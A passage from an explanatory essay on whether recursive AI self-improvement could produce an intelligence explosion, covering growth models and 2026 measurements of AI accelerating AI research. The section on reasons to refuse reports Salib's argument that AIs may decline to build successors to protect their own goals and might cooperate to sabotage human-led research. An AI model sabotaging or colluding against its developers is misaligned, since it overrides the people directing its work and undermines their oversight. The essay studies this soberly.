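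*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws a related distinction between "intelligence", which is what an individual mind can do, and "techne", a broader skill at solving problems that includes the use of tools and other technology. Techne has grown enormously while brains have hardly changed. On this view, civilisation has not exploded, even though it is already a self-improving system. The news site Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expects intelligence to keep growing linearly, as science does.

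Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of Chollet's arguments uses the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that most of those problems have no pattern, while the real world is full of patterns. For example, after *M* heads and *N* tails, a rule due to Laplace puts the chance of another head at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two thirds. The rule works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73%. A person is more general still, and can also predict the next flip when heads and tails strictly alternate. Aaronson also objected to this use of the theorem, which he considers trivial.

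On culture, Yudkowsky points to Go. People learn the game from teachers and a vast record of past games. The program AlphaGo Zero learned it in three days by playing against itself, and became far better than any human. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without the culture that people need. But Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, and the same method could not be used to find out whether a drug works.

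Chalmers replies more generally that designers can give an AI a body and surround it with other intelligent systems. The objection then becomes a question of how quickly the surroundings can improve, much like Thorstad's bottlenecks. The evidence from science is hard to interpret. Researchers have gained computers, statistics and better schooling from scientific discoveries, yet science has not exploded, which supports Chollet. But these discoveries have so far left researchers' brains unchanged, whereas an AI could change its own equivalent of a brain.

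### Doing a task and improving at it

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. His main argument is that doing a task well differs from being able to improve one's ability to do it. For example, deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved deep learning itself. People also find it much easier to learn a task than to become better at learning in general. Average IQ scores have risen over the past century, but only slowly.

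Walsh disputes Chalmers's claim that people would soon be able to improve whatever learning algorithm first produced human-level AI, because progress on such algorithms has been neither quick nor easy. He also doubts that human intelligence is a tipping point. Defenders of that idea say that people are special because they can design new intelligence, but this assumes that people can design the kind that starts runaway improvement, which is what the defenders have to prove.

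Chalmers's restatement in terms of abilities answers part of the objection. Speech recognition need not be self-amplifying, as long as some other ability is. Designing learning algorithms is itself a task, and a system that can do everything a human researcher does can do that too. Walsh's distinction still matters, because a system might be able to design a successor that is not proportionately better at designing the next one.

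### Reasons to refuse

A system able to improve itself might also choose not to. Omohundro expected otherwise, and *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any goal. But Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a more capable AI threatens the AI that creates it for the same reasons it threatens people. The successor may have different goals, it will compete for resources, and nobody knows how to prevent this reliably. Salib adds that talk of an AI's fears can be metaphorical, provided the system acts as if it had them.

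Suppose an AI that makes paper clips considers building a better version of itself. If it copies its goal as "maximise the paper clips that *I* make", it creates a competitor. It could instead give both of them a single shared score, but training on a score does not guarantee that a system will care about that score. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal, because it always made paper clips that way. Its successor may discover that casting them is faster and come to value casting instead, which would be a disaster by the first AI's values.

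Researchers have seen goals go wrong in this way. One team trained an agent to open chests in a world where keys were scarce and each chest used up a key. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys, although half of them were useless.

An AI that rewrote its own code instead of building a successor would still put its goals at risk, because retraining can change them too. Salib points out that the changed system would want to keep its new goals. Faster hardware is less risky, but getting it may take a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice.

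An AI has a reason to delay improving itself if it understands the danger of doing so before it knows how to give a successor its own goals, but if it learns to pass on its goals first, it can improve without a pause. Salib thinks understanding the danger is the easiest of these abilities, followed by self-improvement and then passing on goals. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly the human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

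The argument depends heavily on that condition. Salib accepts that people may keep improving AI whatever the AIs prefer, although he suggests that AIs might cooperate to sabotage the research. Also, if most AIs refuse to improve themselves but a few do not care whether their goals survive, those few will be the ones that improve. Chalmers makes a similar point about a single AI+ that greatly values creating more intelligent successors, provided that it comes first and the others cannot stop it.

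Uncertainty about a successor's goals also need not stop an AI from building it. For example, an AI might expect to achieve 40% of what it wants by itself, 90% if it builds a successor that shares its goals, and nothing if the successor's goals differ. Building the successor is then worth the risk if the chance of shared goals is above 44%. If rivals are improving and the AI would achieve only 10% without a successor, a 12% chance is enough. Salib's argument therefore works best for an AI that is already doing well and has no competitors.

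### What recent progress has changed

Walsh's evidence is the most outdated. In 2016 he wrote that every improvement to deep learning had come from people, but AI systems now propose and test changes to machine-learning programs and help develop their successors. The improvement procedure that evolved in *Hyperagents* even carried over to a new subject, but its early advantage did not last, so Walsh's distinction between improving and getting better at improving still matters.

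Chollet's claim that every AI is highly specialised is also much less convincing now. In 2017 he could cite programs that only played Go or only classified images, but a single language model can now write software, prove theorems and translate. This progress also supports Chalmers's second premise. Salib notes that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved along a roughly continuous scale, which is what an extendible method should produce.

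Thorstad's objection remains largely unanswered. Developers have achieved these gains while rapidly increasing their spending and computing power, so ideas could still be getting harder to find. A few years of fast progress are also a local observation, like Turing's computer. Answering him would require measuring how much effort each successive improvement takes once AI supplies a large share of that effort.

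Salib's proposed order of abilities looks right so far. GPT-4 could explain the risk that one AI poses to another but was not yet very good at machine-learning research. His prediction of a plateau remains untested because people are still driving the improvement. The coding agents that rewrote themselves followed instructions in the researchers' software, so they never faced the choice he describes.

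### What a self-model contributes

Chalmers's extendible method does not have to come from a self-model, since engineers or another AI can extend a learning algorithm from outside. The engineer Igor Aleksander objected that people would need complete self-knowledge to design anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers answered that people could copy a brain without understanding it, or use machine learning to reach intelligence in a way quite unlike how humans did. If he is right, limits on self-knowledge would not prevent an intelligence explosion, but something other than self-knowledge would drive it.

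Self-knowledge could matter most in brain emulation. Making a copy of a brain more exact does not make it more intelligent, so further progress requires understanding how the copy works. An emulated researcher might gain that understanding by experimenting on copies of herself, which would make emulation an extendible method, although another researcher could study the same copies.

For other kinds of AI, a self-model might make each round of self-improvement more effective by showing which faults to fix. It could drive an explosion only if systems with better self-models also created successors with even better ones. But a detailed model of one system may be largely wrong about its successor, particularly if the successor has a new design. Only the skill of building self-models carries over, and nobody has measured whether that skill grows from one generation to the next.

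Salib's argument reverses the self-awareness argument, in which self-knowledge leads only to faster improvement. To see the danger in a successor, a system has to know that it has goals and that the successor's might differ. Salib thinks deliberate self-improvement requires the same knowledge, so any system able to start the process on its own initiative would also be able to see a reason to stop.

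More self-knowledge could remove a system's reason to stop improving itself. A system that could read its own goals precisely might be able to build them into its successor and then improve safely. Today's language models can explain the danger of creating a successor with different goals, but their own goals, so far as they have any, are spread across billions of weights that neither they nor their makers can yet fully interpret.

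## What growth would have to look like to reach a singularity

In growth models, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems can fizzle out, produce steady percentage growth, or reach a singularity in the strict sense, with infinite capability at a finite date. The outcome depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next and how long each round takes.

### The standard equation

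Most of these models start from one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

Here *A* is capability, *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* sets how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures *A* by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. By that measure, *A* doubled about every nine months.

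The table shows how *A* grows from a starting value of 1 when *k* is 0.5 a year.

| *r* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 12.25 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 148 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | Infinite from year 4 |
| 2 | 2 | Infinite | – |

When *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed of progress, and growth is exponential. The percentage growth rate keeps falling if *r* is below 1 and keeps rising if *r* is above 1, in which case *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. After one year the curves are still close together.

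*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) gives the time until the singularity as 1/(*k*(*r* − 1)), if *r* is above 1 and *A* starts at 1. To illustrate the model, Kendiukhov supposes that machines double in performance every 18 months, that they have to improve 100-fold to match human engineers, and that they then take over their own design with *r* = 2. Under these assumptions, the singularity is about 12 years away, and machines spend the first ten years catching up with human engineers.

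The equation allows nothing between exponential growth and a singularity, since *A* reaches infinity at a finite date even when *r* = 1.001. Other equations allow growth in between. Kendiukhov shows that if d*A*/d*t* = *kA* ln *A*, then *A* grows doubly exponentially, which means that its logarithm grows exponentially. This is much faster than exponential growth, but *A* is still finite at every date. Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who is closely associated with the idea of a singularity, found this kind of growth more plausible than growth that reaches infinity.

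### How research can feed itself

Economists derive *r* from the way research works. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, the speed of discovery is

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · *L*^*λ* · *A*^(1 − *β*)

where *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* is positive because good ideas get harder to find, which was Thorstad's main objection. With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth slows down as *A* rises.

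Suppose that AI systems running on a fixed stock of computers do all the research. Doubling the efficiency of their software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives the standard equation with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, which is above 1 whenever *λ* is larger than *β*.

For example, let *λ* be 0.7. Doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers, which makes discovery 1.62 times as fast. If *β* is 0.5, harder ideas slow percentage growth by a factor of 1.41, so growth is still 15% faster than before. If *β* is 0.9, they slow it by a factor of 1.87, so growth is 13% slower.

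This derivation counts researchers and ignores how good they are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that it implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computing on those tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord agrees that the usual models describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he treats them as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Treating them this way is reasonable only if the AI can already do every part of the research, because any part it can't do will block progress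 however many copies run.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the threshold with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and each doubling of the software's efficiency doubles the number of researchers. The first doubling needs two papers, so one researcher takes two months. If the next needs six papers, two researchers take three months. If the one after needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the infinite series of doublings finishes in eight months.

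Eth and Davidson also use the letter *r*, but for something else. Their *r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. To keep the two apart, "returns" will mean their *r* from here on. If twice as many researchers work exactly twice as fast, returns equal 1/*β*, and the exponent in the standard equation is 2 − 1/returns. The threshold is 1 on both scales, but other values differ:

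| Returns | Exponent *r* in the standard equation | Effort for a doubling, compared with the last | Time for a doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.19 times | 0.59 times |

Even returns below 1 can bring fast progress for a while. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling of software takes a month and returns are 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in just under a year before slowing further.

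Researchers can estimate returns before AI does any of the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI estimated returns of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that trial-and-error learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate returns of 4 for algorithms in general, which improved by about 28% a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7%.

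They then adjust upwards, because efficiency figures leave out new abilities, which might double the returns, and because several kinds of software improvement multiply one another, which might double them again. Their best guess is between 1 and 4. Both adjustments are judgements, and together they could quadruple an estimate, so the lower end of the range deserves more weight than the upper. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also reports estimates on both sides of 1, for image recognition, trial-and-error learning and language models, but warns that the available measures of both research effort and results are very imperfect.

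Past returns may also overstate what an automated laboratory could achieve. Human research staffs grew gradually, whereas a laboratory might switch on a million AI researchers at once. If many of them duplicate each other's work, the extra labour achieves less than the historical figures imply. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives limits of this kind as its main reason for expecting a delay.

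Cunningham and colleagues use a third definition: the percentage by which discovery speeds up when *A* rises by 1%, through all routes combined. In the standard equation, this is the exponent *r*, so the threshold is again 1. To give laboratories something they could measure, they use an index that combines AI systems' scores on many benchmarks. The loop sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is 9%, based on how much faster engineers report working since coding agents appeared. This is below the threshold but has been rising.

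Some models include a second feedback loop, in which higher economic output pays for more research. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and automating 5% of work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The 5% is modest, but full automation of software research is a very demanding assumption.

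### Does scarce computing power block the loop?

The historical estimates come from years when computing power, which AI researchers use to run experiments, was growing rapidly. Much of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may therefore have come from new hardware. If so, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting for results.

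Suppose that researchers and experiments matter equally, so that doubling either one makes discovery 1.41 times as fast and doubling both makes it twice as fast, and let *β* be 0.7. Doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. If it also halves the compute needed for a useful experiment, both inputs double, and *r* is 1 + 1 − 0.7 = 1.3. If useful experiments need as much compute as before, only the number of researchers doubles, and *r* is 1 + 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.8. Growth reaches a singularity in the first case but not in the second, although the cases differ only in how much compute a useful experiment needs.

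Eth and Davidson give reasons to expect experiments to need less computing power. If better algorithms let researchers train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments on that scale. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers might also design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early.

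But Eth and Davidson also point out that each new generation of hardware may have brought its own easy discoveries, algorithms that work only at the new scale. With fixed hardware, those discoveries would run out. Cunningham and colleagues add that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in computing power, and that high-quality data could also become scarce. Allowing for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson cut their range for returns to between 0.5 and 2. In the standard equation, that range runs from *r* = 0 (steady linear growth) to *r* = 1.5 (a singularity). The evidence doesn't settle whether software alone could sustain an explosion.

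Hardware could also improve. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that better software alone would be enough to sustain acceleration at about 50%. It gives about 65% for better chip designs and manufacturing methods alone, and about 80% for building more chip factories. These are informed guesses, and the feedback loops rated most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, because factories take time to build.

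### When improvement comes in rounds

In the standard equation, every tiny gain speeds up the next one immediately. Ord points out that real AI development comes in rounds. A better training method speeds up research only after somebody has used it to train a new system and put that system to work. The model should therefore include the length of each round, or generation time.

In the earlier example, *A* starts at 1, *k* = 0.5 a year and *r* = 2, so continuous growth reaches infinity after two years. If improvement instead arrives only every six months, each round adds half a year's progress at the speed set when the round began, which is 0.25*A*². The first round takes *A* from 1 to 1.25, and the second takes it to 1.64.

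| Time | Continuous growth | Six-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 1.64 |
| 1.5 years | 4 | 2.31 |
| 2 years | Infinite | 3.65 |
| 3 years | – | 19.2 |
| 4 years | – | 3,202 |
| 5 years | – | 1.6 trillion |

When the continuous equation reaches infinity, capability in the stepwise version is only 3.65, or 10.8 with monthly rounds. The stepwise version later grows very fast but never reaches infinity, because only finitely many rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

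Ord proves that a process of this kind has a singularity if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
2. Capability grows without limit as the rounds continue.

Solomonoff's halving series meets both conditions. Meeting the first takes more than making each round shorter than the last. If the first round takes a year and later ones take 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total eventually exceeds any number of years. If the later rounds instead take 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on, all the rounds together take less than 20 months. The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same dividing line for AI researchers who build their own hardware. The condition is met if each generation's speed, relative to the first, is the square of its generation number, which makes the hundredth generation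 10,000 times as fast. It is not met if speed rises only in proportion to the generation number, which makes the hundredth 100 times as fast.

A process must meet both conditions, however far it exceeds one of them. Suppose each round takes half as long as the last, starting with six months, and adds 1 to a capability that began at 1. After 20 rounds, capability is only 21, but the singularity is 30 seconds away. In the table, capability reaches 1.6 trillion, but no singularity ever comes. A singularity in the strict sense is therefore a poor measure of how dramatic a process would look.

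Doubling time, a more familiar measure of growth, may not show the difference. In the last six months of the table, capability doubles about 19 times, so its doubling time has fallen below ten days. It could keep falling towards zero even though every round still takes six months.

### A floor under the generation time

If every round must take some minimum time, even a second, the first condition fails. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some improvements, such as a new technology for printing chips, take decades per round, and improving pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, takes months.

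Only a few kinds of improvement take seconds. One is a change to an agent's scaffold, the ordinary code around its language model. Ord expects that an agent that repeatedly redesigned its own scaffold would make some progress and then level off, because the model inside stays the same. Such an agent can easily keep its rounds short, but it fails the second condition of his theorem. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors are systems of this type, and their results so far fit his expectation.

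Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a developer could use part of the gain to make training runs three times as fast and the rest to make models ten times as large. They suggest that if every run is somewhat faster than the last, runs could eventually take almost no time. That may be enough for very rapid progress but not for a strict singularity, because run times can shrink toward zero and still add up to an infinite total, as in the series 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

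Ord expects an explosion, if one happens, to go through four phases:

1. Human researchers drive steady exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the research and shortens the rounds, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

Suppose that the first round takes 26 weeks, that each later round is 10% shorter than the one before, and that each round raises capability by 10%. With no minimum round length, the singularity would come after five years. With a minimum of one week, the rounds stop shrinking after about 4.8 years, when capability is 19 times its starting value. Capability grows by about 21% a year at the start and 142-fold a year once the rounds stop shrinking, until something else stops it.

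The third phase assumes that each round keeps adding the same percentage. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle becomes the limit once research is fast enough, but adds that rising difficulty can then end the acceleration. In its model, if laboratories learn from each other's improvements, the field as a whole can accelerate even when no laboratory could do so alone.

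### What the measurements can and cannot reveal

Whether growth appears to reach a singularity depends on the measure too. Engineers often rate a machine by its average time between failures. If an AI system's failure rate falls from one in 100 hours to one in 1,000 and then to zero, this measure goes to infinity, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. Ord raises the same concern about the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks would take a person. The time horizon could become infinite while a system still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

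Taking the logarithm of a measure does not change whether it reaches infinity, but it can change whether its growth counts as super-exponential. For example, the logarithm of a doubly exponential curve is an ordinary exponential.

A few years of data cannot show whether growth will reach a singularity. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would follow *e* to the power 0.05*t*², with *t* in months. This is finite at every date, though many people would suspect a singularity from the first three months. Ord accepts that an *r* above 1 over some range is evidence for an explosion, but only limited evidence, because what happens later can reverse the result. He recommends that laboratories also report their generation times.

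Growth that falls short of a singularity is not necessarily safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed never rose again, the growth curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord warns that this alone could be dangerously fast, because safety research and public institutions might not speed up to match.

### What self-analysis would have to do

For repeated self-analysis to produce a strict singularity, its gains must first add up without limit. Gains that halve with every pass, like the chess program's, do not. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do, although they total only about 14 after a million passes. The gains of the system with 100 flaws are also limited, because its method can find at most 80 of them. For the gains to continue, some passes would have to produce better methods of analysis or new designs.

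Self-analysis would also have to keep shortening the rounds, including the time spent on training and testing the next system. A system with a good self-model might know which of its parts a change would affect and retrain only those, or predict the result of an experiment instead of running it. Today's models are not good at this, and tend to miss which changes to a training program will matter most. Even a perfect self-model could not predict facts about the outside world that the system has never observed, so the system would still have to run some experiments, each of which would take some minimum time.

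A singularity in the loose sense requires much less, and the value of a self-model in reaching one depends heavily on how long a round takes. Suppose better self-knowledge raises the gain per round from 10% to 12%. With two rounds a year, annual growth rises from 21% to 25%. With one round a week, capability grows 363-fold in a year instead of 142-fold.

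## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI developers now use their own models to help build the next ones, so researchers can try to measure the feedback loop that growth models have to assume. Some published figures measure the share of research and development (R&D) that AI carries out, and others measure how fast AI improves. The argument for a singularity holds only if that speed rises.

### How much of the work AI does

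According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models rated it. The figure depends heavily on what counts as leading, and *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) keeps the word in quotation marks. AI judges can also be generous to AI work, as the paper reviewers in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* were. But constant generosity alone could not explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, so the upward trend is more reliable than the 26% figure itself.

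The figures for code are higher. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). These figures measure the amount of code, not its value. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

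Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgement. It took difficult points in real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

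The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International. Both statements can be true, because AI may be doing work that a growing human staff would otherwise have done, which would make it a major factor without making progress any faster. The October statement is better evidence about speed because it rests on an index rather than an executive's judgement.

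### Why a share is not a speed

Suppose a laboratory completes 100 research tasks a month, then gives 26 of them to an AI that finishes them instantly. People do the other 74 one after another at their old pace, so the same work takes 74% as long and research runs 1.35 times as fast. Now suppose instead that people still do all 100 tasks and the AI adds 35 minor ones that nobody would have done otherwise. The AI's share of tasks is again 26% (35 of 135), but the important research goes no faster.

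The share of work led by AI can also understate how much AI speeds up research, because it leaves out any help AI gives people with tasks they still lead.

A laboratory could directly measure whether AI speeds up research by randomly assigning similar projects to teams with the latest AI and teams without it. Both groups would need the same computing budget and equally good staff, and they would be compared on how much they improved a model rather than how much code they wrote. The experiment would have to run for months, since the value of many ideas only becomes clear in a large training run. A company with competitors has little reason to withhold its best tools from half its researchers for that long.

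Surveying staff takes far fewer resources but is less reliable. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's employee survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk from automated research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was problematic, and METR's earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

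### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public measurement of speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

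METR based its public estimate on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is only the scores catching up with the models' abilities.

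Some of the evidence comes from models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace. Recent internal models make that view hard to defend, and raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9.

Outsiders also can't check most of the argument. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so releasing it might not settle the matter.

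The benchmarks also limit what the finding shows about a research programme, where most of the work is messier. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that many of the tasks have clear answers and that it is uncertain how well the result carries over to messier work.

The difference between 1.9 and 2 has some importance because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. The company reaches it when capabilities advance, or seem likely to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic publicly described AI's effect on its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in it.

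In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A laboratory can speed up because it hires more people, buys more chips or finds a better training method. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica, the evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

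A speed-up of this size has happened before, probably for a different reason. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI says this coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it includes most of that faster period. But the episode shows that the rate of progress can nearly double after a change in training methods, and a new method discovered in late 2025 could have had a similar effect.

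Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks 80% is too high. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

where R&D compute is the computing power that tests researchers' ideas. If only labour grows, it has to increase about 3.5-fold to double software progress. But a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute as well. If both inputs double, software progress also doubles, and labour alone would have made it only 1.46 times as fast. AI's contribution is then a little under half of the extra speed.

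Tadepalli infers the extra compute from this incentive, which is weaker evidence than a record of what Anthropic spent. AI is also partly responsible for any speedup if the company bought the compute because AI had made it worth having. But the distinction between AI's direct contribution and that of extra compute is crucial to whether the loop can sustain itself, because extra chips have to be manufactured.

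### Algorithms and computing power

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outside estimates have usually been too high. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

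These statements are consistent because a laboratory uses compute both to train the finished model and to run the experiments that find better algorithms. If the final training run needs less compute than outsiders thought, better software can improve a model a lot on a given stock of chips. But researchers still need chips to discover those improvements, so Kaplan's account doesn't show that the loop could run without more chips.

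Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his company's record a month earlier. Pretraining loss is a useful second measure of progress because it does not depend on a choice of benchmark tasks. But it excludes gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it could miss much of a recent acceleration.

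### How much faster the researchers must be working

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger gain for the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

1. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, the improvement in algorithms has to supply all the extra speed. If each had provided half of past growth, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total.
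2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments grows no faster, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in algorithms. Cotra takes a gain of two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour has to keep growing merely to hold the new pace. After several months of this, she suggests, the gain may have to be about tenfold.

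A tenfold gain here means that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every calendar day, which is worth much more than having ten colleagues. Kaplan's account lowers the figure. If algorithms had supplied four fifths of past growth instead of half, they would need to improve only 2.25 times as fast, and the second step would require about five times the labour.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that speeding up labour about fivefold would double the pace of overall progress. He puts the speedup needed in the AI Futures Project's model at around eightfold, and disputes a claim by Anthropic that implied about fortyfold.

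Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as productive, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her tenfold estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because estimates of the labour gain behind the same doubling of progress range from fivefold to fortyfold, and METR had good reasons to distrust self-reports like these. It is safer to treat the twofold gain in progress as the measurement and the tenfold gain in labour as an inference from it that depends on a model.

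### Two readings of the same evidence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the *AI 2027* scenario, gave METR's estimate great weight. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which puts it five months ahead of their scenario. All of them forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

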